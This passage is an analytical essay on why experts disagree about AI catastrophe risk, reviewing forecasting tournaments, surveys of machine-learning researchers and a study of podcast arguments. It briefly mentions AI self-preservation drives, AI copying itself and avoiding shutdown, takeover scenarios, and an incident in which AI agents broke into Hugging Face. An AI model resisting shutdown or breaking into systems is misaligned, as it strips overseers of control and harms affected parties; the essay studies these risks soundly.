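The two groups gave almost the same chance of powerful AI arriving this century, so disagreement about its arrival explains almost none of the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's forecast of catastrophe by its chance of powerful AI gives the risk once that AI exists, which is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. This calculation is rough, since a group's medians may come from different people.

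Zvi could reply that this is the wrong milestone. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, which is closer to his second pill than his third. The groups disagreed much more about how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant field. Some sceptics also thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that many small tasks would still require people.

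Part of the claim holds given that reply, but Rosenberg and colleagues list three other sources of the gap: how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society will respond. The first is a disagreement about alignment itself, and the third is about human behavior.

Someone who forecasts a low chance of catastrophe may still consider alignment important. The study defined catastrophe as AI causing human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that kept billions of people comfortable wouldn't count. One sceptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance. The sceptics' median forecast for roughly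 that event was 1%, so by this person's standard the two groups had little reason to disagree about policy.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose the participants for their opposing views, so the study shows what can lead informed people to disagree but not how common either view is.

### Why the gap barely closed

The participants had eight weeks to persuade each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of posts by Karnofsky, and members of the two groups regularly held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. They did this well, but the sceptics' median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

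The concerned group's median forecast fell by five points. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, though not always because of the sceptics. Three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4.

The groups also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked these questions by how much the answer would change someone's forecast on average, so a shocking event counted for little if it was very unlikely.

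One of their examples shows how modest even a good crux can be. A concerned person starts at 25% and sees a one-in-five chance that something reassuring will happen by 2030. If it does, the forecast falls to 6.2%. Otherwise it rises to 29.7%. The average has to equal the starting point, because a person who already expected to become less worried should be less worried now:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

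The answer leaves this person slightly more worried four times out of five. An equally informative question would move a sceptic's forecast from 1% to either 3.4% or 0.4%, both far below the concerned group's figure.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

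Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes. This is a problem for Zvi's view, because people who mainly disagreed about capabilities should learn a lot from watching them develop. Forecasters may disagree too little about the next few years for events in those years to show who is right. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. Both dates were too late, and the five-year difference was small compared with their disagreement about extinction.

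Opponents who work together sometimes change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes scholars who had worked on joint projects with people they disagreed with. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. But scholars can often test their competing theories with an experiment, while the AI forecasters were arguing about events up to 77 years away.

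### When experts expect AGI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

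Superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did, but in the 2022 tournament their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction had been only about an eighth of the experts' estimate. This hints that expecting AGI sooner is not enough to make people worry, but it doesn't prove it, because the two exercises took place four years apart and may have involved different people.

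### Two outlooks among AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines which beliefs are associated with concern about AI. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a major conference. Of these, 111 took part, about two-thirds of them academics.

Respondents' answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

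| Average agreement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
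| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The first two rows fit Zvi's claim, since safety researchers expected more from current methods and worried more. But the groups gave fairly similar answers about self-preservation and very different ones about the off-switch, so they seem to disagree more about whether people can stop AI than about what goals it will have.

People in the "tool" cluster also tended to want AGI sooner, presumably because they think it would change a great deal. They may therefore share the concerned group's expectations of AI's impact without sharing its fears.

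The safety researchers' column may represent only seven people, since every figure in it is a multiple of one-seventh, to within rounding.

Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. A respondent could agree that researchers should be concerned without thinking that they should be very concerned or put alignment first.

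According to Field, larger surveys by AI Impacts, which covered thousands of authors from the same conference, found that roughly 40% put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10%. That figure covers every kind of catastrophe, so it doesn't show how many were thinking of misaligned goals.

### What optimists and pessimists argue about

Another way to test Zvi's claim is to examine the arguments people make. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025 and since revised) used language models to analyse nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast. Two models separately broke each guest's reasoning about AI into premises, and a third compared their work and produced the final version.

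The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from different guests, including guests who had never met. The models judged the two conclusions incompatible in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. They looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a difference that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

| Kind of premise | Example | Share of root disagreements about existential risk | Share of root disagreements about jobs |
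|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | An AI assistant will block manipulation by other AI | 40% | 38% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 26% | 48% |
| Current or past fact | No complex software has stayed free of bugs | 19% | 8% |
| Value judgement | Human extinction is unacceptable | 11% | 7% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. The researchers illustrate the pattern by comparing Yann LeCun, an optimist, with Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a disaster, and whether people's history of finding countermeasures to new technology is relevant to an irreversible disaster.

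Forecasts make up only about a quarter of the roots, and some of them concern things other than capability, which counts against a simple version of Zvi's claim. But causal premises can also depend on capability. For example, whether an AI assistant could block manipulation depends on how persuasive the attacking AI is. Ten of the optimistic speakers also argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is the kind of disagreement Zvi has in mind. A smaller group of optimistic arguments relied instead on the idea that AI will lack dangerous drives because people design it.

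The claim fits better in the debate about jobs, where forecasts account for nearly half the roots. This is probably because knowing what AI would do to employment would settle most of that debate, while someone who knew only how capable AI would become would still have to work out what it would do with its abilities.

The percentages describe arguments by guests on one podcast and don't measure how many people hold each view. The same conclusions, fewer than 200 in total, also recur across the pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this repetition when they calculated their margins of error, and still found that causal premises and forecasts caused more disagreement than their share of the arguments would suggest.

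Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 chains of reasoning that the models extracted. That check doesn't cover the later steps, in which the models identified and classified the disagreements. The models also had to infer many premises that speakers never stated, including over 40% of the value judgements. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons a guest gives on a podcast may not be the ones that convinced the guest.

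### Would learning the arguments change people's minds?

Even where expected impact and concern are correlated, the expectation may not cause the concern. Worried people may follow AI more closely and come to expect more from it, or something else may influence both.

Field suspects that some sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to say that others exaggerate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05), even if the link is causal.

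Field also ran a small experiment, the only direct test of cause and effect in these studies. Participants read a randomly chosen passage about AI, most of which warned of danger. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. A few minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for months of study. But the sceptical forecasters had put in about 80 hours each and hardly changed their views, so those views are hard to attribute to ignorance.

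Selection could produce the same correlation without any argument changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers are already worried about AI. Half of them look up instrumental convergence, and a tenth of the other 900 come across it. Then 36% of those who know the term are worried, compared with 6% of those who don't. This could have happened in Field's sample, since worried people are more likely to become safety researchers and perhaps more likely to answer a survey about AI safety.

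A better study would follow the same people for several years. Zvi's explanation would look stronger if their concern usually rose soon after they began to expect AI to have a bigger impact, and weaker if the concern came first.

### Interests and standards of evidence

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) says he thinks most of the disagreement about AI risk comes from sincerely held assumptions. People often accuse sceptics of wanting to get rich from AI, and worried researchers of wanting publicity and donations. Nielsen calls these explanations too glib, because many worried people have given up fortunes to work on safety, and sceptics have more interest in staying alive than in making money.

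His reply rebuts the charge of deliberate dishonesty better than the charge of wishful thinking, since people can sincerely believe what suits them. In Field's survey, people in industry were the most likely to say that others exaggerate catastrophic risks, as one would expect from self-interest. But they were also the least likely to say that safety work wastes time, though the differences were small.

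Nielsen's essay is also a problem for Zvi's claim. It assumes that superintelligence has already arrived, and even under that assumption people can disagree about whether safeguards on AI models would last, or whether some cheap technology could destroy humanity. Nielsen expects AI to have an enormous impact but doubts that alignment is the right priority. Expecting more impact has made him more worried about AI but no more enthusiastic about alignment. He fears that someone could use superintelligence to find a cheap way to destroy humanity even if most AI systems were aligned, and that much alignment work speeds up dangerous progress.

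People also differ in what they accept as evidence. The sceptical forecasters started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

A contributor to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an EA Forum discussion, suggests that most machine learning researchers don't have a probability of catastrophe in mind. They may set the possibility aside until they see evidence for it. If so, a survey that asks them for a number may create an opinion they didn't have.

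Differing standards of evidence could explain why people who expect AI to have more impact also tend to be more concerned about alignment. Forecasts of superintelligence and arguments for misalignment both rely on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet, so someone who distrusts that kind of reasoning will tend to reject both.

This explanation is fairly easy to test. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics would revise their views after real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, and they collected the forecasts three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether incidents like that one have changed the sceptics' views more than the 80 hours of argument did.
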